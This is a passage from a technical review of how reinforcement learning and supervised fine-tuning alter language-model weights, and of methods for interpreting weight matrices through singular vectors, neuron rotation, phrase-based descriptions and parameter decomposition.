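The updates were sparse but not low-rank. In four models, the rank of ΔW was over 99% of the maximum. A matrix of mostly zeros can still have full rank, as a large identity matrix does.

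Sparsity depends more on the training data than on whether the method counts as reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues tested both kinds of method on text the model was already likely to produce and on less familiar text. DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, counts as reinforcement learning here.

| Method | Model | Familiar text? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
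| Supervised, on the model's own correct answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Yes | 91.2% |
| Supervised, on other text | Llama-3.1-8B | No | 6.8% |
| DPO | Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 81.4% |
| DPO | Zephyr-7B | No | 7.7% |

The models differ, so this isn't a clean experiment, but the gaps are large.

A weight that appears unchanged may have changed by too little to alter its stored value. Language models usually store and use their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with only about two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart. According to *AuroraRL* (2026), most weights in Qwen3-8B lie between 0.001 and 0.1, while one step of reinforcement learning usually changes a weight by between 0.0000001 and 0.000001. Even at 0.000001 per step, a weight of 0.01 would need about 30 steps in the same direction before its BF16 value changed.

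Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, confirmed that this happens in practice. About 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% kept the same BF16 value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that over 99.4% of the weights changed in the 32-bit copy that the training software keeps, but under 1% changed in BF16. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

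Rounding almost completely explains the sparsity of single steps. Over a whole run, small updates add up in the 32-bit copy, so a weight still looks unchanged at the end only if its updates were tiny or mostly cancelled each other out. Reinforcement learning makes this likely because it uses low learning rates. Miahi and Belilovsky used a rate of 0.000003, and their training became unstable above about 0.000005. Sparsity therefore mainly indicates that the total change was small relative to the weights.

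### The path not taken

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that rounding hides small changes but argue that it doesn't explain where the visible ones occur. They first replaced the test used by Mukherjee and colleagues, which treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001 and so would miss a weight doubling from 0.000001 to 0.000002. Using a tolerance that scales with the weight, they found that 36–92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

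Next, they compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one block, of the weights that changed in either of two runs, 55–60% changed in both, compared with the 37–47% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along certain rows or columns.

They also found that the top singular directions rotated, and the singular values changed, only slightly after reinforcement learning but much more after supervised fine-tuning. This was also true of two versions of Qwen3-14B, one trained with each method, that performed equally well on maths.

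Finally, they looked at "principal weights", the largest entries in each matrix when it is rebuilt from its largest singular values. Reinforcement learning visibly changed fewer of these than chance would predict, and more of the weights closest to zero.

Their explanation has three parts, which they call gates. The first is that each step of reinforcement learning changes the model's output probabilities only slightly, which limits the size of ΔW. The second is that the structure of the pre-trained model steers this small change away from its principal directions. The third is that BF16 hides the smallest changes. The mathematics behind the first two gates includes these bounds:

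```
‖ΔW‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)
sin(rotation of the top k directions) ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / (σ_k − σ_{k+1})
|change in σ_k| ≤ ‖ΔW‖
```

K is the largest allowed shift in the output probabilities, and μ is a lower limit on how strongly those probabilities respond to changes in the weights. The last two bounds hold for any update of a given size, even a random one, so they can't explain why an update would avoid the principal directions.

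Rounding could also explain the evidence from principal weights. Principal weights tend to be large, and a large weight needs a larger change before its BF16 value moves. If training changed all weights by similar amounts, the visible changes would be mostly in small weights. Zhu and colleagues report that the overlap drops further when they exclude principal weights close to zero, but the principal weights that remain are larger, so rounding hides more of their changes. A better test would measure changes in the 32-bit weights, or compare principal weights with other weights of the same size.

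### Scrambling, freezing and steering the updates

Zhu and colleagues also rotated the value and output matrices in two layers of Qwen3-4B without changing the model's function, and in one of the two layers they also shuffled the attention heads. They then trained the model and checked whether the same positions changed as in an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the altered layers and stayed high elsewhere.

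They take this as causal evidence that the model's geometry steers the updates. The result does show that the pattern depends on how the weights are laid out. But shuffling heads moves their weights to new positions, so the overlap would fall even if training changed exactly the same heads. The rotations also leave every singular value unchanged, so the experiment doesn't test whether the spectrum steers the updates.

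Freezing part of the model gives better evidence. When Zhu and colleagues trained only weights that were non-principal or close to zero, about 70% of the total, the model followed nearly the same course as in full training and reached similar accuracy. Training only the principal half of the weights worked worst. Rounding could have slowed this run too, since large weights need more steps before their rounded values change, but the result fits the claim that reinforcement learning doesn't need to change the principal weights.

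They also tested PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from a matrix's largest singular components. It was no better than ordinary LoRA for reinforcement learning and often collapsed at higher learning rates, which they attribute to forcing updates into principal directions. However, *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites later work which found that MiLoRA, which starts from the smallest components, could be unstable too, and attributed the instability to the scale of the starting values. If that explanation is right, PiSSA's collapse is only weak evidence that updating principal directions causes the problem.

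### One direction, in two senses

A matrix can have full rank and still act mostly through one direction. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest singular value of each ΔW, with its input and output directions, scaled the result up to the size of the full update, and added it to the base model. For updates from reinforcement learning, the resulting models scored on average 99% as high as the fully trained ones. Updates from supervised fine-tuning and distillation needed more directions.

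The figure of over 99% that Cai and colleagues report is a ratio of total scores, though they describe it as the share of the gains recovered. If training raised a model's score from 60% to 80%, a ratio of 99% would mean a score of 79.2%, which recovers 96% of the gain. This is still a striking result for a rank-one update.

It is also compatible with the nearly full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues measured, since plain rank counts even tiny singular values. Rounding could even create the high rank, because if most entries of a low-rank update are too small to show up in BF16, the scattered entries that remain will usually form a matrix of much higher rank.

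In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use "rank-1" in a different sense, to describe the path ΔW takes during training. For each matrix, they flatten the ΔW at every checkpoint into a row, stack the rows, and find the direction in weight space that best describes the trajectory. If every weight moved at its own constant rate, the trajectory would have rank one even if ΔW had full rank.

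Movement along this direction was close to a straight line in time, so the researchers could predict the end of training from its beginning. For Qwen3-4B-Base, they extrapolated from the first 15% of a 500-step run. The predicted model scored 85.6% on the MATH benchmark, and the trained model scored 85.5%. For Qwen3-8B-Base, they extrapolated from the first 20%, and the predicted model scored 87.4%, compared with 88.5% for the trained one. Extrapolating from two checkpoints without an SVD gave 82.8% for the 4B model and 87.2% for the 8B model, so steady drift accounts for much of the success.

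These tests mostly cover mathematical reasoning, and a single direction may work less well for other behaviour. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) found that a few strong directions carried most of the behaviour learned from preferences, but that the many weak ones seemed necessary for the full range of that behaviour.

### Which part of reinforcement learning makes the difference?

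Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning differ in several ways at once, including the source of the text, the learning rate and the treatment of wrong answers. Liu and colleagues separated some of these by training rank-16 adapters for eight models in four ways, over the same range of learning rates:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers written by a model.
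3. The same written answers, but with the average reward for each question subtracted from every answer's reward.
4. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, which also subtracts the average but has the model write new answers during training.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question and two are correct. Each correct answer starts with a weight of 1 in training, and each wrong answer with a weight of 0. Subtracting the average, 0.25, changes these weights to 0.75 and −0.25. They then add up to zero, so any training effect that all eight answers share equally, such as learning their format, cancels out.

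To measure how concentrated an update was, Liu and colleagues used the effective rank:

```
p_i = σᵢ² / (sum of all σ²)
effective rank = exp(− sum of p_i ln p_i)
```

This is 16 if all 16 singular values are equal, and close to 1 if one dominates. Under GRPO it fell during training at every learning rate. In supervised fine-tuning it rose after about 25 steps at intermediate learning rates. Training on written answers without the subtraction behaved like supervised fine-tuning, and adding the subtraction made it behave like GRPO. The subtraction therefore separates the two patterns in these experiments, and the model doesn't have to write new answers during training for the GRPO pattern to appear.

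Liu and colleagues explain this with a simplified model. In the model, fitting the data concentrates the update in the directions that respond most, while random noise in the gradients spreads it out. Subtracting the average weakens the noise more than the fitting, so the update becomes more concentrated.

Liu and colleagues also found that, at low learning rates, GRPO rotated the singular vectors of the adapter's update, ΔW, faster than supervised fine-tuning did. This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhu and colleagues, who found less rotation under reinforcement learning, because they measured the singular vectors of W itself. The directions of a small ΔW can rotate a lot while W's top directions hardly move.

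Reinforcement learning leaves no single mark on the weights. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers produces updates that resemble those of reinforcement learning in sparsity, but those of ordinary supervised fine-tuning in effective rank.

### Can the methods still be equivalent?

In late 2026, *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning* summarised recent research as showing that supervised fine-tuning makes dense changes along principal directions, while reinforcement learning makes sparse changes away from them. This does not necessarily contradict He and Cao's claim of equivalence, because the two sides measure different things.

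| Study | Measurement | Depends on the size of ΔW? |
|---|---|---|
| He and Cao | Whether singular values scale uniformly and both sides of W rotate alike | Only weakly, if ΔW is small |
| Shuttleworth and colleagues | New top directions in W | Yes |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Share of stored weights that changed | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Movement of W's singular values and top directions; positions of changed weights | Yes |
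| Cai and colleagues | Performance of ΔW's top direction, scaled up | Not directly |
| Liu and colleagues | Effective rank of ΔW | No |

The two sides even use "preserving the spectrum" differently. Zhu and colleagues measure the drift of the singular values as:

```
drift = ‖σ_after − σ_before‖ / ‖σ_before‖
```

If training multiplied every singular value by 0.90, as it nearly did in the Qwen2.5-Math instruct models, the drift would be 0.10. Because every value changed by the same ratio, He and Cao would describe the same matrix as having kept its spectrum.

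He and Cao's rotation score can also miss an intruder, because it averages over all directions. In a matrix with 1,536 directions, ten intruders could move the score as little as a tenth of the way from perfect pairing to no pairing.

Both sets of measurements can be right, because two updates can share the properties He and Cao measure just by being small, and have almost nothing else in common. He and Cao's results support the claim that the methods change W in similar ways, but not the broader conclusion that they have equivalent effects on the weights.

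The evidence also doesn't show that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning work in separate regions of weight space. Cai and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and distillation changed the weights 10 to 100 times as much as reinforcement learning did. The two Qwen3-14B models were matched on maths performance but not on update size, which alone could explain much of the difference in rotation, drift and sparsity. Scaling the supervised update down to the size of the reinforcement learning update and repeating the measurements would show how much of the difference remains.

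## Can single directions in a weight matrix be read as concepts?

Ranks and angles show how training changed a matrix's directions, but not what any direction means. To interpret a direction, researchers usually multiply it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score per token, and look at the highest-scoring tokens. If those tokens are "puppy", "kitten" and "veterinarian" for an output direction, they might conclude that the matrix adds information about pets to the residual stream along that direction.

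### One direction of an attention head

In GPT-2 medium, the product W_O W_V, which determines what information a head moves, is a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix. Its rank is at most 64, because the head has only 64 internal dimensions, so its SVD has at most 64 pairs of input and output directions with a non-zero gain. Suppose the head gives a share p of its attention to a position whose vector is x. The pair with input direction v, output direction u and singular value σ then has these effects:

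```
added to the residual stream:     p σ (v · x) u
change in the score of token t:   p σ (v · x) (w_t · u)
```

Here w_t is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. The second line leaves out the final normalisation and anything later layers do with the added vector.

For example, if the residual stream has three dimensions and u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), p = 0.5, σ = 1.5 and v · x = 2, the factor in front of w_t · u is 1.5.

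| Token | Row of the unembedding | Row · u | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| flame | (1, 2, 0) | 2.2 | +3.3 |
| fire | (2, 1, 0) | 2.0 | +3.0 |
| the | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| ice | (−1, −2, 1) | −2.2 | −3.3 |

Each direction needs two lists, one for each end. The top of this list makes u look like a fire direction, but if v · x were −2, all the signs would flip and the same pair would promote "ice". The lists also don't show when the head uses the direction, which depends on the attention and on v. One can compare v with the tokens' embedding vectors in the same way.

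### Tables, eigenvalues and singular vectors

Elhage and colleagues read whole matrices like this in 2021. Multiplying W_O W_V by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other gives the *output–value circuit*, a table of how much attending to each token raises the score of every other token. The *query–key circuit* combines W_Q and W_K with the embedding on both sides to give a table of how strongly each token attends to every other. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so they looked for ways to summarise the tables.

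One summary detects heads that copy. If an eigenvector of the output–value table has a positive eigenvalue, attending to that combination of tokens raises the scores of the same combination. Random matrices have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but in 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model, positive eigenvalues clearly dominated. Inspecting the tables confirmed that these heads copy. Positive eigenvalues are not proof, though, as a table for two tokens shows:

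```
|  5   4 |
| −2  −1 |
```

The matrix has positive eigenvalues, 3 and 1, but its bottom right entry is −1, so attending to the second token makes that token less likely.

The tables also explain some mistakes. A head that promotes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because what it adds after attending to "keep" doesn't depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

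In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of the AI company Conjecture read the singular vectors of GPT-2's heads and feed-forward matrices. One late head had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. To estimate how common such directions were, they labelled 960 directions of GPT-2 medium's W_in matrices by hand, 40 per layer. They counted a direction as meaningful if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens shared a theme. They judged about 70–80% of the directions in the later layers to be meaningful, but most directions in the first five or so layers had no clear theme.

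Millidge and Black then had GPT-3 label the top 30 directions of every feed-forward matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, and used a second prompt to check each label. The share judged meaningful rose from about 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones. In the hand labelling, the first direction usually had no theme beyond very common or very rare tokens, and the meaningful share fell again among the weaker directions, whereas GPT-3 found about the same share at every rank. Millidge and Black warned that GPT-3 was biased towards finding a meaning, so the higher figures are probably overestimates.

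### What would a random direction give?

Labelling every direction in a fixed range protects against cherry-picking, but not against the human tendency to find a theme in any list of words. As a control, Millidge and Black also read the singular vectors of random matrices and found no themes. An untrained model would be an even weaker control, because its embeddings are random too and its word lists are bound to be gibberish.

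A stricter control would use random directions from the part of the residual stream that the trained model uses. Related tokens have similar rows in the unembedding, so a direction there could produce related words even if it were not a singular vector of any weight matrix. One could test this by randomly rotating a head's 64 output directions within the subspace they span. If the rotated directions gave equally good word lists, the head's subspace would be meaningful, but its singular vectors would not be special. This could easily happen where singular values are nearly equal, since tiny changes to the matrix then mix the corresponding vectors.

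Some tokens also have unusually long rows in the unembedding matrix, often because they were rare in training. These tokens can appear near the top of unrelated lists because of their row length, not because of the matrix under study.

### Early layers

A list of tokens describes what a direction would do if it went directly to the unembedding. But when a direction comes from the first layer of a deep model, dozens of later layers can transform it before it gets there. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, measured how much this matters in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers. They cut each output matrix into blocks of columns, took the SVD of every block, and added each output direction to the residual stream. They then computed the rank correlation between the actual changes in token scores and the changes predicted from the unembedding.

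| Layers | Feed-forward output | Attention output |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 (last) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

The high value for the last feed-forward layer mostly confirms that the arithmetic is right, because only the normalisation and the unembedding come after it. In the early feed-forward layers, the lists barely predict the eventual effect, which could explain why Millidge and Black found so few themes there. The early directions may well have meanings that only later layers turn into tokens.

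Adding a direction by hand shows what would happen if the layer wrote along it, but not whether the layer does. Manvi and Tajreen therefore ran text through the model and measured how much of each layer's output lay along each direction. In feed-forward layer 6, after subtracting the share of a random direction, the average share was 1.6% for the singular vectors of the whole matrix and 10.7% for those of the blocks. The comparison is biased towards blocks, which weakens their conclusion that blocks work better. With the default block size, each method supplies 36 directions. The whole-matrix directions are perpendicular, so their shares can't add up to more than 100%, and their average can't exceed 2.8%. Directions from different blocks can nearly coincide, so their shares can count the same output many times. The whole-matrix average of 1.6% means that 36 of the 2,304 possible directions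 carried more than half of the layer's output, which is good evidence that the model makes heavy use of the matrix's strongest directions.

### Feed-forward matrices

One can't multiply the two feed-forward matrices together as in an attention head, because a non-linear function sits between them. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026), a paper at the ICML conference, splits them into rank-one parts called detector–effector units. In each unit, one singular vector detects a pattern in the input and controls how strongly the unit adds the other vector to the output. For W_out, the input is the list a of neuron activations, and the layer's direct effect on a token's score is a sum over the units:

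```
direct change in the score of token t = sum over i of  σ_i (v_i · a) (w_t · u_i)
```

Xue and Andrzejak rank units by their direct causal contribution to a prediction. In the GPT-2 family, their method found the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that first train a sparse autoencoder or a similar stand-in for the model. The decomposition also reproduces the original weights exactly, which such stand-ins don't. But this doesn't show that the units are natural to the model, because contributions from any other complete set of perpendicular input directions would add up to the same total. The detector in W_out also responds to a combination of neurons, so finding which text activates it still requires working out what those neurons respond to.

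Neurons themselves often respond to several unrelated things. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate these with a method called ROTATE, which uses a statistic, kurtosis, in place of a judge. Kurtosis is about 3 if a direction's token scores follow a bell curve, and much higher if a few tokens stand far out from the rest. If 50 of 100,000 tokens had scores of 12 and the others followed a standard bell curve, the kurtosis would be about 11.6. Starting from a neuron's weight vector w, ROTATE searches for a direction v that maximises:

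```
λ · log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + cosine(v, w)
```

The second term keeps v close to the neuron, and λ sets the balance. ROTATE then masks the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times in all.

Some evidence suggests that kurtosis tracks meaning. In Llama-2-7B, the typical neuron that earlier researchers linked to a single concept had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers. Kurtosis also rises sharply early in OLMo-2-7B's training, so it isn't just a product of the architecture.

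To test the directions on new text, Avrahamy and colleagues picked 100 neurons at random from each of four layers. A language model described each direction from its top 50 tokens and the texts that matched it best, then wrote 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A direction passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the texts that fitted. They ran the same test on the best alternative built from a sparse autoencoder.

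| Share of directions that passed | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Best sparse autoencoder | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Random baseline | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |

The test is lenient, because irrelevant descriptions should pass only about 5% of the time but the random baseline passed 17–25%. ROTATE still did clearly better than the alternatives. A simpler method, which repeatedly lists and masks the top tokens of the original weight vector, did no better than chance in Gemma. This is serious evidence against reading neurons from their top tokens alone, particularly because Gemma uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, which should make its input directions easier to read.

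Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single directions from the neurons' input weights. Activity fell towards zero on the texts assigned to the removed direction and barely changed on others. Part of this follows from assigning each text to the direction it aligned with most. Removing a direction v from a neuron's input weights w lowers its input by (w · v)(v · x), where x is the text's activation vector, and this drop is largest for the texts assigned to v. Repeating the experiment with random directions equally close to w would show how much of the separation comes from the assignment method.

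### When do concepts line up with singular vectors?

Singular vectors are always perpendicular, and there is no obvious reason why a model's concepts should be. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied whether singular vectors still align with concepts in the query–key product, which Millidge and Black had found much harder to read. They trained a toy model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, with a head that should attend whenever one feature was in the query position and another in the key position. After training, the head had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along the two features. In a larger model with 20 such pairs, the features in the pairs became nearly perpendicular, and each pair lined up with its own singular vectors.

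They also proved where the singular vector should point for a single pair. If x is the feature that the head looks for in the query, and the columns of X are all the features that can occur there:

```
u is proportional to (X Xᵀ)⁻¹ x
```

u points along x if the features are spread evenly in all directions, but not if they overlap. For example, suppose there are two features, (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, and a head detects the first. The formula gives u proportional to (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the first feature and perpendicular to the second, which the head should not respond to. Reading the tokens along u would give a mixture of the first concept and the opposite of the second. In the toy model, though, the average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, even with overlaps near the largest that Franco and colleagues estimated for GPT-2.

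Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers tested an indirect prediction. A head's attention score is a sum of one term per singular pair, and if singular vectors match features, only a few terms should be large for any two tokens. The researchers used a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In Pythia-160M, the heads known to handle this task typically needed only one to four terms to reach the total. This count can make the score look simpler than it is, because a few large positive terms can reach the total even when many others cancel out. But the terms became more concentrated during training, and the effect disappeared when the researchers kept the singular values and randomly rotated the singular vectors, which is the kind of control that token lists need.

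The largest terms often belonged to some of the smallest singular values, so reading only a head's directions with the largest singular values could miss the ones that matter for a given sentence.

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) found that, on the same task, a head previously known for copying the right name combines several functions along different singular directions. Some of these directions remained hard to interpret.

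### Describing directions with phrases

For some directions, single words are too narrow. A direction for red apples might match "red" or "apple" and lose the combination. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, address this with SITH, a method they presented at the CVPR conference. It works on CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space, so one can compare the output directions of its image half with the vectors of ordinary phrases. SITH describes each direction as a sum of a few phrases:

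1. Choose the phrase that best matches the direction.
2. Fit the chosen phrases to the direction, allowing only positive coefficients, and subtract the result.
3. Score each remaining phrase by how well it matches what is left, plus λ times its average similarity to the phrases already chosen.
4. Add the best one, and repeat from step 2 until there are enough phrases.

They applied this to the last four layers of a CLIP model, which have 16 heads each and 64 directions per head. One direction was described by phrases including "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". Another was described by "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". Together these suggest pairs of things, which would be hard to guess from any one phrase.

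Choosing the phrases most similar to each direction gave coherent lists that reconstructed the directions poorly. Dropping the similarity term from step 3 gave better reconstructions but less coherent lists. SITH fell between the two on both measures. A language model rated the coherence, but its ratings are weak evidence about CLIP because step 3 selects phrases for their similarity to one another. Running SITH on random directions would show how much coherence the algorithm produces by itself.

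Replacing the last layer's directions with their reconstructions hardly changed CLIP's accuracy on several image classification tests. This confirms that the reconstructions are close to the original directions, but any other phrases that added up to nearly the same vectors would have given similar accuracy.

Gentile and colleagues ran a better check, using models whose training subject was known. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on photographs of flowers, pets and birds, then described the singular vectors of the difference between each model's weights and the original weights. A language model rated most of the descriptions as relevant to the right subject. The descriptions included "alpine flowers" for the flower model and "chiffchaff" for the bird model.

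### Editing a direction

If a direction stands for a concept, deleting it should change behaviour that involves the concept without affecting other behaviour. Millidge and Black deleted a "fire" direction from one of GPT-2's late heads. On a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire", the word's probability fell much more than when they deleted other directions, and deleting an "ice" direction raised it. But deleting one direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because other heads and layers contributed to the same predictions.

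Experiments that swap activations between inputs need more care. Suppose the first of two activations varies with a concept but has no effect on the output, while the second affects the output but is normally zero. Two inputs give (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Replacing the first input's component along (1, 1)/√2 with the second input's turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). The output changes, so the direction seems to control the concept, but the change occurs only because the swap set the second activation to −1 instead of its normal zero. Deleting a direction from the weights is safer in this respect because it only removes something the matrix contributes.

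SITH's best result comes from deleting directions in CLIP's weights. The test used Waterbirds, a set of images in which many birds appear against the wrong background, such as a water bird on land. CLIP often classifies these birds by their surroundings. Gentile and colleagues used a language model to pick out the directions whose phrases described backgrounds, then set those directions' singular values to zero. They compared this with deleting whole heads chosen by TextSpan, an older method that describes heads from their activations on a large set of images.

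| Deleted from CLIP | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Equally many random directions | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Heads chosen by TextSpan | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Directions chosen by SITH | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Deleting the directions selected by their phrases improved accuracy, while deleting random ones slightly reduced it. This is strong evidence that many of the background descriptions were right. It is weaker evidence for working with single directions, because deleting whole heads produced most of the same gain.

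Other edits did much less. Strengthening directions related to a classification task and weakening the rest raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points on three datasets. Deleting directions associated with nudity and violence, to make CLIP return safe matches for unsafe queries, raised the success rate from 38.9% to 40.4% for unsafe images and from 29.3% to 29.5% for unsafe text. A version of CLIP trained for this purpose reached 62.3% and 46.3%. The feed-forward layers, which SITH doesn't edit, may hold much of the relevant information.

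## Can weights be divided into parts that each do one thing?

An SVD divides a matrix into parts that are perpendicular to one another and never outnumber its dimensions. Some singular vectors do line up with concepts, but a model can also use its dimensions in ways that no SVD can reveal. The smallest example has two dimensions and three *features*, properties of the input that the model represents as directions. The directions are 120 degrees apart:

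```
f₁ = (1, 0)     f₂ = (−½, √3/2)     f₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

W = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ + f₃f₃ᵀ = | 1.5   0  |
                            |  0   1.5 |
```

Each of the three parts detects one feature and passes it on. Their sum, W, multiplies every input by 1.5, so both singular values are 1.5 and any two perpendicular directions can serve as singular vectors. The three feature directions can't be recovered from W, and neither can their number. Five features 72 degrees apart would give 2.5 times the identity matrix, which differs from W only in scale.

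Storing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*. It works when few features are present at once. If only f₁ is present, the output is (1.5, 0), and its dot products with the three features are 1.5, −0.75 and −0.75, so a later step that picks the largest will choose f₁. If all three features are present, they cancel out and the information is lost.

Finding the three parts requires considering how the model uses W. Suppose features arrive one at a time and the next step only picks the largest dot product. Then, when the input is f₁, deleting one or both of the other parts does not change the answer. Dividing W along the horizontal and vertical axes also leaves only one necessary part per input, the horizontal part for f₁ and the vertical part for f₂ or f₃. But the vertical part then handles two features, while each part in the three-part division handles only one.

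### What parameter decomposition requires

*Parameter decomposition* searches for divisions like this in real networks. Braun and colleagues proposed it in January 2025. The interpretability company Goodfire published the most developed version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), in May 2026. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements:

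1. The parts add up to the model's weights.
2. Each input needs as few parts as possible.
3. Deleting any combination of the other parts, completely or partly, hardly changes the output.
4. Each part is as simple as possible.

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of a model's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France. Removing this knowledge from the weights should do no harm on prompts where it is irrelevant.

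In VPD, each part is a rank-one matrix, with one input direction v and one output direction u. Unlike in an SVD, the directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has dimensions:

```
W  = sum over c of  u_c v_cᵀ  +  Δ
W' = sum over c of  m_c u_c v_cᵀ  +  m_Δ Δ,     where g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1
```

Δ is whatever the parts leave out, and training pushes it towards zero. A second network uses the model's activations to predict an importance g_c, between 0 and 1, for every part at every position in the text. A part with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 may have any strength m_c from 0 to 1. Training runs the model with W' in place of W, and adjusts the parts and the second network so that the predictions match the original ones while the importances stay low.

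The third requirement rules out inventing a separate part for each text in the training data, built to reproduce the model's output on that text alone. Each text would need only one part, but the collection would be a lookup table with no relation to how the model works. This division fails the requirement because switching some of the other parts back on would ruin the output.

A rank-one part isn't necessarily simple. If two unrelated parts have the same output direction, their sum u v₁ᵀ + u v₂ᵀ = u (v₁ + v₂)ᵀ still has rank one. VPD therefore adds a penalty proportional to s·log₂(1 + s) for a part that the model needs s times. The penalty for one part needed 1,000 times is about 10% larger than the total for two parts needed 500 times each, which favors splitting them.

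Each new version fixed problems with the previous one. In the original, attribution-based version, every part was a full set of weights, so storing 100 parts took as much memory as storing 100 models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) switched to rank-one parts and set the strengths of unneeded parts at random. This version was less sensitive to its settings and no longer shrank the weights it learned, but researchers still used it mainly on toy models. VPD added the penalty on frequent use and the "adversarial" step, a search for the strengths that damage the predictions most.

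### A small language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They then decomposed its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, which contain about 28 million of the parameters, into as many as 38,912 parts. Only about 10,000 of the parts mattered on any appreciable amount of text, and the average position in the text needed 205 of those, or about 2%.

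The table shows how well the model predicts new text when it runs on these parts without Δ. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it predicted equally well.

| Parts kept | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
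| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

When the loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, the model typically assigns about a fifth less probability to the correct next token. It still writes similar text, but it loses much of what it learned in the later stages of training.

The third requirement holds only against a weak search. After a 20-step search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded parts, the divergence from the original predictions (zero if they are identical) was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25.3, and the model's output was wrecked. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness, but argue that complete robustness would be too strict. Parts in superposition always interfere slightly, and a thorough search can find combinations in which these small effects add up and change the output, even if the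 division is right. They don't know how much robustness is enough to meet this requirement, which is their most important one.

There is better evidence that the number of parts reflects something about the model, because allowing two or four times as many didn't increase the number in use. By contrast, features seem to split in *transcoders*, sparse networks that imitate a model's feed-forward layers. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave transcoders eight times as many features, 57% of the features in one smaller transcoder matched more than one feature in the larger one.

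The parts themselves are less stable. Across runs of VPD with different random seeds, the best-matching output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 and the input directions 0.52, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a list of a model's parts is partly a choice among descriptions that could all be accurate.

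### Attention spread over several heads

Transcoders cover only feed-forward layers, but parameter decomposition works on any weight matrix. In attention, the product that determines where a head looks becomes a sum over pairs of parts:

```
W_Qᵀ W_K = sum over query parts c and key parts k of  v_c (u_c · u_k) v_kᵀ
```

The dot product for each head uses only that head's section of the output directions. (The formula leaves out the adjustment for the distance between positions.) The weights therefore show how strongly each pair interacts, but researchers still need text to find out what v_c and v_k respond to.

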